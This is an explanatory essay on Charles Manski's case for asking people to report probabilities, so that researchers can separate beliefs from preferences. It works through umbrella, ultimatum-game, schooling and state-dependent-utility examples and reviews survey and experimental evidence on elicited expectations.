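# Charles Manski's Case for Measuring Expectations to Separate Beliefs from Preferences

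## Why choices alone do not show what people believe and want

The case for measuring expectations is an argument about how to study decisions that people make under uncertainty. Such a decision depends both on how much the person values each possible outcome and on how likely the person thinks each outcome is. Someone who sees only the decision often cannot tell which of the two accounts for it. The economist Charles Manski therefore proposes that researchers ask people for their probabilities and study the answers together with the choices. (Computer scientists who want machines to infer human goals from human behaviour face the same difficulty.)

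Manski has been a professor at Northwestern University since 1997 and works mainly on econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. The BBVA Foundation gave him its Frontiers of Knowledge Award in 2026 and credits him with methods that give a range for an unknown quantity when the evidence does not support a single number.

### The basic terms

A person's preferences are how much they value each outcome. Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A person's beliefs are the probabilities they assign to what may happen. Manski calls these probabilities expectations. Elicitation means asking people to report their expectations, usually as a percent chance.

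Economists usually assume that people combine their beliefs and preferences by maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by the person's probability for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a stroll with or without an umbrella. With numbers added for illustration, a walker might assign a utility of 10 to a dry stroll with free hands, 8 to a stroll with an umbrella in any weather, and 0 to a soaking. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

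Revealed preference analysis uses people's choices to infer how they decide. If a shopper buys tea when coffee costs the same, a researcher can infer that she prefers tea, and can use her purchases at various prices to predict what she would buy at others. This works because the shopper knows what she is getting. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that choices no longer clearly reveal preferences when people don't know the outcomes, because the researcher then has to infer their beliefs as well.

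In the umbrella example, suppose a second walker thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent but does not much mind getting wet, and rates a soaking at 6 instead of 0. For him, going without has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, so he takes an umbrella too. A researcher could watch both walkers on a thousand identical mornings and still not be able to tell which was which. This is a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible answer. The problem here is the kind of data, so watching more mornings of the same sort would not help.

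Still, given the values of 10 and 8, someone who carries an umbrella cannot both think rain unlikely and hardly mind it. Economists speak of partial identification when data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range. Suppose the researcher now asks the first walker for the chance of rain, and she truthfully answers "30 percent". Her utility for a soaking must then be below about 3.3, or she would have left the umbrella behind. That range is much narrower than before, but the researcher still cannot tell her exact utility.

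The difference between the walkers starts to matter when something changes. If both trust a forecast of a 25 percent chance of rain, the first still takes her umbrella and the second leaves his at home. Economists usually want their estimates for counterfactual predictions, which are predictions of what people would do if conditions or information changed.

### Six proposers in the ultimatum game

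Manski's clearest illustration is the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in which one player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. Both get their shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that many people care about fairness. But a proposer who cares only about money might also offer half, for fear that the responder will refuse anything less.

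Let the sum be $12 and the offer c dollars. Manski considers two utility functions. A selfish proposer values an accepted offer at 12 − c, the money he keeps. A fair proposer values it at (12 − c) × c, the product of the two shares, which is largest when they are equal. Both value a refusal at zero. Each proposer also holds one of three beliefs about the chance that the responder will accept (the names are added here for convenience):

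- Optimistic: the chance is 1/2 + c/12 up to an offer of $6, and 1 from there on. Even an offer of nothing has an even chance.
- Cautious: the chance is c/(12 − c) up to $6, and 1 from there on. It climbs from zero to certainty at the even split.
- Pessimistic: the chance is c/12 throughout, so that only an offer of the whole $12 is certain to succeed.

For an offer of c dollars, up to $6, the selfish optimist's expected utility is (12 − c)(1/2 + c/12), or 6 + c/2 − c²/12. This is highest at c = 3, where he has a three-in-four chance of keeping $9, worth $6.75 on average. An even split would give him a certain $6, so he offers $3.

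The fair pessimist's expected utility from offering $c is (12 − c) × c × c/12, or c² − c³/12, which peaks at c = 8. She likes equal shares best, but she gives away more than half because she thinks an offer of $8 has a two-in-three chance of acceptance and an even split has only a one-in-two chance.

With the cautious belief the algebra is shorter. The selfish proposer's expected utility up to $6 is (12 − c) × c/(12 − c), which is just c, so each extra dollar he offers raises it by one. Beyond $6 the responder is certain to accept anyway, and he would only be giving money away. The fair proposer's expected utility is c² up to $6 and falls after that. Both stop at $6. The same steps give the remaining offers:

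| Belief about the responder | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $3 | $6 |
| Cautious | $6 | $6 |
| Pessimistic | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. An offer of $3 or $8 would reveal the type of the person who made it, but only because the researcher has assumed that no other types exist.

If the researcher also asks each proposer how likely the responder is to accept various offers, the answers can help distinguish fair proposers from selfish ones. An optimist who offers $6 is fair, since a selfish optimist would have offered $3, while a pessimist who offers $6 is selfish. But cautious proposers offer $6 whether they are fair or selfish, so one choice may not be enough to show a person's preferences even when the researcher knows the person's beliefs exactly.

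Observing a second choice, in a game where the responder must accept any offer, would help separate the proposers' preferences from their beliefs. The selfish proposer would then offer nothing, and the fair one would still offer $6. The two cautious types, who make the same offer in the original game, would therefore make different offers in this one. A researcher who had attributed all the even splits to fairness would predict the new game badly.

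Manski's hypothetical example shows that an even split by itself is weak evidence that proposers are not selfish. It isn't evidence that real proposers are selfish.

### Students who seem not to care about pay

In the ultimatum game, the researcher is left unsure, but a wrong assumption about beliefs can also leave a researcher confident and mistaken. Manski had worked out such a case a decade earlier for the decision to go to college. Economists treat schooling as an investment and call what a person gains from it, compared with not enrolling, the returns to schooling. A student's decision must depend on what the student thinks those returns are. Economists had mostly made assumptions about these beliefs instead of asking students, and their assumptions differed. Richard Freeman, in a 1971 study, assumed that male students expected the average income of earlier students in the same field.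 Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen, in 1979, assumed that young people knew how incomes actually depended on their own ability.

In *Adolescent Econometricians*, Manski (1993) asked what follows if the economist picks the wrong assumption. In his model, young people know their own ability, z, and taste for schooling, v. Income is measured in logs, with income from going straight to work set to zero. Income after schooling averages α + βz but varies with luck, so β measures how much ability adds to a graduate's pay. Young people enrol if the income they expect after schooling, plus v, exceeds zero.

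Manski supposes that students form their income expectations by looking at the graduates of the previous generation. If students can see how able those graduates were, each expects to earn what graduates of the same ability earned, and this expectation is correct. If they cannot see ability, every student expects to earn the average income of all graduates.

Suppose an economist can measure ability and has data on who enrolled. He assumes that students know what people of their own ability will earn, and that the taste for schooling is unrelated to ability. If so, enrolment should rise with ability, since abler students gain more from schooling, and the steepness of the rise should show how strongly students respond to income. But if students in fact saw only the average income across all abilities, they would all expect the same income, and able students would enrol no more often than others.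 The economist would then conclude that students do not care about the returns to schooling.

Suppose college adds $20,000 a year to the pay of strong students and nothing to that of weak ones. The two groups are equally large, and all students know only that graduates gain $10,000 on average. Strong and weak students therefore weigh the same $10,000 against their own tastes and enrol at the same rate. An economist who assumes that students know their own gains would conclude that a $20,000 difference has no effect on enrolment. But if the average gain rose to $15,000 and students heard about it, enrolment would rise in both groups, while a government that relied on the economist's finding would expect no change.

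The economist Eric Hanushek, who commented on Manski's chapter in the same volume, objected that the results depended heavily on differences in the taste for schooling, and that many of them seemed to vanish if tastes did not enter the model systematically. His objection is fair for some of the chapter's comparisons, but it does not apply to the mistake just described, which arises when tastes are unrelated to ability. The economist who makes that mistake is right about tastes and wrong only about what students know.

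### The case against assuming correct beliefs

The usual way around this problem is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs equal the true probabilities, given what they know. If the true chance of rain on such mornings is 30 percent, researchers assume the walker believes it is 30 percent, and can then infer her preferences from whether she carries an umbrella. Manski thinks this assumption is often "implausible in the extreme".

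Manski's main reason is that people have to learn the true probabilities from what they can observe, and they face the same obstacles as the economists who study them. By the time of the 1993 chapter, economists had researched the returns to schooling for thirty years and published perhaps hundreds of studies. They still disagreed about which personal characteristics to take into account and how to allow for students choosing whether to enrol. It is therefore odd to assume that every eighteen-year-old knows what the returns are.

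A student also cannot observe some of what she needs to know. She can see what her cousin earned after college, but not what the cousin would have earned without it. She can't work this out by comparing graduates with everyone else, because the people who went to college are the ones who expected to benefit from it. To correct for that, she would need to know how other people decide whether to go, which is what the economists are trying to find out.

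Experience does not always correct mistaken beliefs, as one case in Manski's schooling model shows. In this case, students see only the average income of graduates, and abler people also tend to like school more. Graduates are therefore abler than the population as a whole, and their average income is higher than a typical young person would earn by enrolling. The next generation expects that average and enrols accordingly, and its graduates do earn it. Each generation's graduates thus confirm the forecast, even though it is too high for the typical young person.

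Even if people's beliefs are correct given their information, an economist still has to specify what that information is. Manski observes that in practice researchers write down a model of the economy, declare it true, and assume that the people in the model believe it too. He suspects they do this partly because it is tidy and partly because, with only data on choices, they would otherwise have to make some other assumption with no better support.

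This argument concerns what people can learn. It does not measure how wrong they are, and it is stronger for some decisions than for others. A commuter who drives the same road every day probably has a fair idea of how often it is jammed, and Manski acknowledges that economists have described learning processes that reveal some features of the true probabilities in particular circumstances. But most people choose a college once and wait years for the result, so they have little chance to learn from experience.

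### Savage's theorem and the condition it needs

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to contradict Manski. It shows that a person's choices can, under certain conditions, determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities. Savage's setting has states, which are the ways the world might turn out, and acts, which assign an outcome to every state. Going out without an umbrella is an act that assigns a soaking to rain and a pleasant stroll to dry weather. Suppose a researcher knows how a person ranks every possible act, and the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, which are mostly conditions about consistency. Then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ranking orders acts by expected utility, with a unique probability for each event and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

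It is based on betting. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely. Finer comparisons give numerical probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 30 of them red, and she thinks each ball is equally likely to be drawn. If she is indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and winning it if she draws a red ball, her probability of rain is 30 percent.

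Choices of this kind would distinguish all six types of proposer in the ultimatum game, including the cautious ones. The researcher could offer proposers side bets on whether the responder would accept $4, and could let them choose between a guaranteed even split and a guaranteed $12 for themselves. So the example shows how little a single offer reveals, but it does not prove that choices can never separate beliefs from preferences.

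No researcher has the choice data that Savage's theory assumes. His list of acts has to include some that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. Manski calls the set-up a thought experiment. Economists typically observe only one or a few decisions from each of many people who differ from one another.

The other difficulty would remain even if a researcher knew every choice that Savage's theorem requires. The theorem yields a person's actual beliefs only if the utility of a prize does not depend on which state occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts an old example in which this condition fails. A man is paralysed and may recover within the year. His wife would get more out of extra money if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together, so her utility is state-dependent.

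Suppose the wife thinks recovery and no recovery are equally likely, and a dollar gives her 2 units of utility if he recovers and 1 if he does not. A bet that pays x dollars if he recovers and y dollars otherwise has an expected utility of ½ × 2x + ½ × 1y, or x + y/2. A second woman believes the chance of recovery is 2/3, and a dollar gives her 1 unit of utility either way. Her expected utility from the bet is ⅔x + ⅓y. This is always two thirds of the wife's figure, so the two women rank all such bets in the same order. For example, both are indifferent between $100 if he recovers and $200 if he does not. An analyst who assumes that utility does not depend on the state will infer that both women believe the chance of recovery is 2/3, although the wife believes it is 1/2.

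Other numbers would fit these choices equally well. Each state enters expected utility only through the product of its probability and the utility of what happens there, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that any set of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero will fit the same choices, once the utilities are rescaled to match. Two of Savage's axioms seem to rule this out but do not. One requires a person to rank outcomes in the same order whichever state occurs, and the other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she would rather bet on. The wife satisfies both, because she prefers more money to less in either state and would rather stake any given prize on recovery.

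The error can be large. In Tsakas's example, the wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think his chance of recovery is 90 percent. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she must think his chance is 75 percent.

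Which description is right can matter even if both predict the same bets. Tsakas (2022) argues in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that people often want to know beliefs for their own sake, in reply to some theorists who hold that treating utility as state-independent is a harmless convention. An investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to know what the expert thinks will happen, not whether the expert will buy a house. The convention can also lead to wrong predictions of choices. Suppose a doctor whom both women trust puts the chance of recovery at 50 percent. The wife already believed that, so she bets as before. The other woman lowers her estimate from 2/3 and now values a dollar equally in both states, so she takes the $200 over the $100. Savage himself called the problem serious in a letter to the mathematician Robert Aumann, and said he would live with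 it "until something better comes along".

Baccelli finds that, with further assumptions, choices can still identify a person's beliefs if the person has some influence over which state occurs or follows certain rules other than expected utility. He concludes that choice data of Savage's kind cannot identify the beliefs of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who has no such influence.

In 1993 Manski wrote that choice data alone "cannot disentangle" preferences, expectations and opportunities. That is too strong as a general claim, because a rich enough set of choices does separate beliefs from preferences if we assume that utility is state-independent. His weaker claim in 2004, that observed choices "may be consistent with many alternative specifications" of preferences and expectations, is correct. Economists usually have only a few choices per person, so many pairs of beliefs and preferences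 will often fit. Even all the choices Savage imagined would identify a single pair only if we assumed state-independence, which those choices cannot test. Reported beliefs provide evidence beyond the choices themselves. If the wife says "50 percent", and that is what she thinks, her bets show that a dollar is worth twice as much to her if her husband recovers.

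## Asking people for probabilities: the survey evidence

Economists could have collected people's expectations decades before they did, but most held that one should believe what people do and not what they say. Manski looked for evidence for this view and found little. In 1946 Fritz Machlup had criticised interviews in which economists asked businessmen about their expected costs and revenues. In the 1950s and early 1960s a Federal Reserve committee, and later the economist F. Thomas Juster, doubted that answers to a University of Michigan survey helped predict what households would do. But the Michigan interviewers had asked people to answer in words, for example to say whether their family would be better or worse off in a year. These answers are hard to compare, because one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely".

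Juster later tried asking people for numerical probabilities. He reasoned that someone who says she intends to buy a car within six months means only that "yes" is a better answer than "no". In 1966 he proposed a scale that paired phrases with probabilities, from "no chance" (1 in 100) through "good possibility" (6 in 10) to "certain" (99 in 100). The resulting probabilities were better than yes-or-no intentions at predicting who would buy. Market researchers took up the idea, but economists mostly ignored it until the 1990s.

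### How much a yes-or-no answer leaves out

In 1990 Manski worked out how little a forecaster can learn from yes-or-no intentions. A Gallup poll from February 2000, for example, asked Americans whether they would be more likely to vote for Al Gore or George W. Bush. If everyone will vote for one of the two, and people's probabilities for their own votes are right on average, Gore's expected share is the average of everyone's probability of voting for him. That probability is between 50 and 100 percent for someone who answers "Gore" and between 0 and 50 percent for someone who answers "Bush."

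If 60 percent answer "Gore", his share of the vote is lowest when each of them has a 50 percent chance of voting for him and the Bush supporters have no chance of doing so. That gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. His share is highest when the Gore supporters are certain to vote for him and the Bush supporters each have a 50 percent chance of doing so, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. In general, if a fraction f answers "Gore", his share lies between f/2 and (1 + f)/2. This range is always 50 points wide, however many people the pollster interviews.

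Asking for probabilities removes this uncertainty. Before the 2000 election, Manski ran a trial with 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, who answered both kinds of question. Ten said they would "probably" vote, but one of them put the chance at 40 percent and six put it at 100 percent. Two people who named Bush as their choice were far from decided. One reported a 60 percent chance of voting for him, and the other reported 40 percent, with the rest spread over three rivals.

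### How interviewers elicit a belief

Manski and the economist Jeff Dominitz designed the Survey of Economic Expectations, a US telephone survey that ran from 1994 to 2002 after a trial version in 1993. Interviewers began by explaining the percent-chance scale, suggesting, for example, that 2 or 5 percent might mean "almost no chance" and 80 percent or so a "very good chance". For practice, they asked respondents for the chance of rain the next day.

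An event that either happens or does not, such as losing one's job, needs only one question. Income can take many values, so in the 1993 trial the interviewer first asked for the lowest and highest household income the respondent thought possible in the coming year. The interviewer then chose four thresholds based on those answers and asked for the percent chance that income would fall below each. Starting from the respondent's own figures was meant to encourage people to think about the whole range of possibilities and to keep the interviewer from influencing them by mentioning a number first.

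Suppose a woman puts the chance of an income below $30,000 at 10 percent, below $40,000 at 40 percent, below $50,000 at 75 percent and below $60,000 at 95 percent. Her answers imply a 35 percent chance of an income between $40,000 and $50,000, but they do not show which incomes within that range she finds most likely. To fill such gaps, Dominitz and Manski assumed that each person's beliefs follow a log-normal curve, which has a single hump and a long tail of high incomes. The curve is determined by its median, M, and its interquartile range, Q, which is the width of the range containing the middle half of the probability. They chose the M and Q that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the four answers and the probabilities implied by the curve. For this woman, M is about $42,000 and Q about $14,000.

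The shape of the curve is an assumption, and four answers are too few to test it well. Earlier research on saving had usually assumed a fixed relationship between the income people expect and how uncertain they are about it. But Dominitz and Manski found that people who expected the same income (M) differed substantially in their uncertainty (Q), which may be one reason otherwise similar households save different amounts.

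### How accurate the answers are

The most direct check is to follow the same people over time. In 1992 interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey of older people, asked respondents for their chance of living to 75. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry later found that those who died within two years had given an average chance of 45 percent, while those who survived had given 65 percent, so people at greater risk had some knowledge of that risk. This comparison cannot show whether 65 percent was too high or too low. Hurd and McGarry had earlier found that average answers were close to the survival rates in a 1990 life table, although the table may have been slightly out of date because life expectancy was rising.

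Dominitz and Manski used a different check, which does not require finding the same people again. They compared what 1,036 members of the labour force expected in 1994 with what a new sample of 1,024 reported in 1995:

| Event within a year | Men: expected | Men: happened | Women: expected | Women: happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 15% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Job loss | 15% | 18% | 21% | 18% |
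| Burglary | 16% | 5% | 17% | 3% |

People's expectations about health insurance and job loss were fairly accurate on average, though the 1994 question was about losing a job and the 1995 question was about having been out of work and looking. For burglary, the expected rate was three to six times the actual one. The method assumes that no common shock hit everyone between 1994 and 1995, since a sudden recession would have made sensible forecasts of job loss look too low. It also tests only averages. If half of a group says 30 percent and half says zero, the group's average matches an actual rate of 15 percent even if nobody in it is right.

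Teenagers made the largest error. In a 1997 national survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20.3 percent on average, with a median of 10 percent. The actual rate was 0.4 percent. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues reported this result, but they also found that the same teenagers gave largely sensible answers about other matters, such as finishing school.

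Answers to some questions are interesting because people disagree so much. From June 2002 to May 2003, interviewers for the Michigan Survey of Consumers asked people for the chance that $1,000 in a diversified stock fund would be worth more a year later. The 3,257 answers averaged 42.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. Few respondents can have had private information about the stock market, so their answers should have been close together if everyone used the public information in the same way, as economists who assume rational expectations usually suppose.

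When Dominitz and Manski looked at people who answered again six months later, the answers had moved a good deal, but much of the disagreement remained. This suggests that the spread is not only noise from careless answers. The best prediction of the second answer was 24.14 plus 0.43 times the first. Someone who first said 80 percent would be expected to say about 59 percent the second time, and someone who first said 20 percent would be expected to say about 33 percent.

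### Accuracy and faithful reporting

Manski's proposal can work even when people's beliefs are mistaken, as long as they report what they actually believe. A family that puts the chance of a burglary at 16 percent may buy an alarm for that reason, so a researcher who wants to explain the purchase needs the family's estimate, not the true rate. Accuracy matters more when people forecast their own choices, as Juster's consumers and the Evanston voters did, because the researcher then uses the answers directly as predictions.

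Researchers can't observe beliefs to compare them with people's answers, so they check whether the answers are consistent and sensible. They mostly are when the question concerns a well-defined event that matters in the person's life. In the accuracy studies, people who soon died had given lower chances of survival, which would be hard to explain if their answers had nothing to do with their beliefs.

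The teenagers' answers are harder to interpret. They may have believed that they had a one-in-five chance of dying, or their answers may have reflected how terrible death would be as well as how likely they thought it was. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, considers the second possibility for both the teenagers and the burglary forecasts. It would be a serious problem for his approach, which asks for probabilities in order to separate beliefs from preferences. But he points out that people did not exaggerate their chances of losing a job or health insurance, which are arguably as traumatic as a burglary, so even if fear distorts some answers, it does not distort all answers about bad events.

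### Refusals, rounding and ranges

When Manski began this work in the early 1990s, sceptics told him that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100 percent. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, at least 95 percent of people typically answered questions about simple events. About 80 percent completed the questions on next year's income, but only 65 percent completed a similar set on their Social Security benefits at age 70. Most people who did not complete the benefit questions had not given a lowest and a highest amount. Refusal is therefore mainly a problem for difficult questions, where the people who answer may be better informed than those who don't.

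Most people round the probabilities they report. Manski and the economist Francesca Molinari examined the 2006 Health and Retirement Study and found that most answers were multiples of ten. But only a small fraction of people gave only 0, 50 and 100 as answers, and about half gave at least one answer such as 35 or 85. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) found in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* that people's rounding habits were quite stable from 2002 to 2014. About half gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5 percent did the opposite.

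This stability lets a researcher infer how much a person rounds from that person's other answers. An answer of "30 percent" could mean anything from 25 to 35 if the person always answers in tens, but it probably means 30 if the person often gives answers such as 32 or 47.

An answer of 50 percent is harder to interpret. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin suggested that some people who say it mean "I don't know", as in the phrase "it's fifty-fifty". Others may have a rough idea but no exact probability, which economists call ambiguity. In 2004 Manski proposed letting people answer with a range, so someone with no idea could say "0 to 100 percent" and someone with a rough idea "30 to 70 percent".

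Manski and Molinari then asked 552 members of an internet panel for their chance of living to 75, and whether the number they gave was exact or was rounded or approximate. More than half, 288 people, said it was rounded or approximate, and 248 of these said they had a range in mind. The ranges were 17.6 percentage points wide on average.

In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked similar questions of a nationally representative sample in the 2016 Health and Retirement Study, where people without dementia gave their chance of developing it. Nearly half gave a range, with a median width of 20 percentage points. People who had first said 0, 50 or 100 did not give wider ranges than others. This is evidence against the idea that "50" usually means "I don't know", at least for this question.

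In the dementia study, however, a sizeable share of those who gave a range gave one that did not contain their own first answer. People with an exact probability in mind also tended at first to overstate small chances and understate large ones. This might explain part of the exaggeration about burglary and early death, but hardly an average estimate of 20 percent when the true rate is below 1 percent.

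Ranges make the researcher's conclusions less precise. When the first walker in the umbrella example said "30 percent", her utility for a soaking had to be below about 3.3. If she says "20 to 40 percent" and has an exact probability within that range, the researcher can conclude only that her utility for a soaking is below 5. If she has no exact probability, expected utility does not determine what she will do, and the researcher also needs a theory of how people choose when their beliefs are vague.

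### Paying for honest answers

People who answer surveys gain nothing by being careful or honest. Manski replies that this is true of every survey question, and that he knows of no evidence that it affects questions about expectations more than others. In laboratory experiments, economists often pay people according to a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happens.

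The simplest is the quadratic scoring rule. Let the outcome be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let r be the stated probability of rain. The person receives $10 minus $10 times the squared difference between the outcome and r. If she believes the probability is p, she expects the squared difference to be

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when r = p, so she does best to report her true belief if she cares only about her average payment. If she believes the probability is 30 percent, she expects $7.90 from reporting 30 percent and $7.50 from reporting 50 percent.

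A cautious person might say 50 percent anyway, because that answer pays $7.50 whether or not it rains, while the honest one pays $9.10 if it stays dry and only $5.10 if it rains. Economists therefore developed the binarized scoring rule, which rewards answers with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The person either wins the prize or doesn't, so the honest answer is best for anyone who wants the highest chance of winning, however cautious they are.

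Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether a payment rule that rewards honest reports leads people to report honestly. They told students the probability that a red urn rather than a blue one had come up, and asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8. Since the students knew the right number, any other answer was false. When the experimenters explained the payment rule and showed the chances of winning for each possible answer, 41.5 percent of reports were false. When they told students only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7 percent were false. The difference was larger for probabilities other than 50 percent, at 52.8 against 20.3 percent, and the false answers given with full details tended towards 50 percent.

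The payments may explain why. If the chance of red is 80 percent, a student who reports it honestly wins the prize 96 percent of the time when the urn is red and 36 percent of the time when it is blue, or 84 percent overall. A student who reports 70 percent wins 91 and 51 percent of the time, or 83 percent overall. A student who looks at these figures can therefore raise the chance of winning when the urn is blue by 15 points while lowering the overall chance by only one point.

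Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men entered tournaments more often than women, partly because they were more overconfident. When students did not see the payment details, the researchers found the same pattern. When students saw the details, men still entered more often, but the reported beliefs no longer showed a difference in confidence. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. These findings do not show that unpaid answers are better. Several earlier experiments had found that payment improves reports, and the students who did not see the details still knew that money was at stake.

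Payment also brings back the problem of state-dependent utility. The wife from the earlier example believes that her husband has a 50 percent chance of recovering, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he does. Under either scoring rule, she does best to report 67 percent, because that answer pays more in the case where she values the money more. An analyst would infer the same wrong number from her bets. She has no such reason to misreport when the question is unpaid.

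Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows how a researcher who does pay could detect the problem by offering the wife one more choice. Suppose the researcher can fund a treatment that would improve the husband's chances. The wife chooses between two coin tosses, one that gives her both the prize and the treatment or neither, and another that gives her exactly one of them. If money is worth more to her when he recovers, she prefers to have the prize and the treatment together, so she picks the first toss, and the researcher learns that her report was too high. Picking the second would mean her report was too low, and indifference would mean it was truthful. The test shows the direction of the error but not its size.

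## What happens when reported beliefs are combined with choices

Economists who have both choices and reported probabilities can put the probabilities into the expected-utility formula and look for the utilities that best explain the choices.

In the umbrella example, suppose all walkers rate a dry stroll with free hands at 10 and a stroll with an umbrella at 8. To find their utility for a soaking, u, a researcher asks many of them for the chance of rain and notes who takes an umbrella. A walker who reports a probability p should go without one if 10(1 − p) + up is more than 8. If walkers who say less than 25 percent go without and those who say more take an umbrella, u must be 2, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Observing many walkers with different beliefs narrows u to a single number, whereas one walker's answer gave only a range.

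People who appear to a researcher to be in the same situation typically choose differently, and as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model with no random element cannot explain this. Researchers therefore add a random term to each option to represent mistakes and passing tastes, then pick the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

Researchers still have to assume that people act on the probabilities they report. If every walker overstated the chance of rain by 10 points, the true switching point would be 15 percent, and u would be about −3.3 instead of 2. Researchers also have to specify how preferences vary from person to person. If the walkers who expect rain also hate getting wet more than others do, they take umbrellas for both reasons, and a researcher who ignores this will overestimate the effect of their beliefs.

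### Ten euros and a Dutch panel

Manski's six proposers in the ultimatum game were hypothetical. For *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (2008), Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest ran the game with real people and asked the proposers for their beliefs. They used an internet panel of about 2,000 households that represents the Dutch population. Their analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game, and 260 proposers in a dictator game, where the responder must accept whatever the proposer gives.

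Each pair had €10 to divide. Proposers could offer €0, €1.50, €3, €4.50, €5.50, €7, €8.50 or €10. The researchers left out the even split so that proposers had to offer more or less than half. Responders said in advance which of the eight offers they would accept.

After choosing, the proposers in the ultimatum game estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. The researchers did not pay them for accuracy. Some proposers, chosen at random, instead estimated how many would reject each offer. Proposers predicted fewer acceptances when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection, and the researchers assumed that their true beliefs lay midway between the answers to the two versions.

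Their utility function allows for a dislike of inequality. If a player gets y euros and the other player gets z, her utility is

- y − α₁(z − y) − α₂(z − y)² when she has less than the other player
- y − β₁(y − z) − β₂(y − z)² when she has more.

All four parameters are zero for a selfish person. For someone with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0, keeping the whole €10 is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, while giving away €4.50 is worth 5.50 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.90, so she would share even if the responder had no say. In the ultimatum game, proposers weight these utilities by their probability of acceptance, as in Manski's example. The researchers let preferences vary with age, education, income and factors they could not observe. They also let beliefs and preferences be correlated, which allows for walkers who both expect rain and hate it.

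For comparison, they estimated a model with rational expectations, in which every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates. The two models fitted the offers of older proposers about equally well. For proposers under 35, the rational-expectations model fitted worse and overpredicted offers of €1.50 by almost 11 percentage points.

The models' predictions differed far more for the dictator game, which the researchers had not used in the estimation. Seven percent of dictators gave nothing, and 51 percent gave €4.50. The model with reported beliefs predicted shares of 7 and 44 percent. The model with rational expectations predicted that 67 percent would give nothing and almost nobody would give €4.50.

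The acceptance rates suggest why. Only 32 percent of responders accepted €3, but 93 percent accepted €4.50. A selfish proposer who knew this would offer €4.50, which earns 0.93 × 5.50 = €5.12 on average, against 0.32 × 7 = €2.24 for an offer of €3. An economist who assumes that proposers knew the rates can therefore attribute many of the near-even offers to self-interest. But the proposers' estimated beliefs about the chance of acceptance rose only from roughly 40 percent at €3 to roughly 55 percent at €4.50. With those beliefs, a selfish proposer would have little reason to prefer either offer, expecting about €2.80 from the lower one and €3.00 from the higher one. Yet more than nine in ten proposers offered €4.50 or €5.50, which points to a dislike of inequality.

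When the researchers simulated the choices of different groups of men without jobs, young and well-educated men made near-even offers mostly because they feared refusal, while older and less educated men made them because they disliked unequal shares. Experiments on students may therefore understate how much the wider population cares about equality.

The comparison slightly favors the model that let proposers' beliefs differ, because that freedom alone could improve its fit over the rational-expectations model, which gave all proposers the same beliefs. The extra freedom is a less convincing explanation of the dictator result, because it does not usually help a model predict data it was not fitted to. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter had already found similar evidence in 2002 in repeated two-player games, where players' moves fitted their stated beliefs better than beliefs that an analyst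 inferred from past moves.

### Spending and expected income

Researchers have also used this approach outside experiments. For *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, Adeline Delavande interviewed women about birth control and combined their expectations about each method with the method they chose. Their beliefs were consistent with actual outcomes on average but varied widely among them. A researcher who assumed that every woman held the correct average belief would have misjudged many of them.

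In *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, Bonhomme and Denis (2023) asked how Italian households would change their spending if income tax rose. A temporary increase lowers only current income, but a permanent one also lowers the income households expect in the future, so the change in spending depends on their beliefs.

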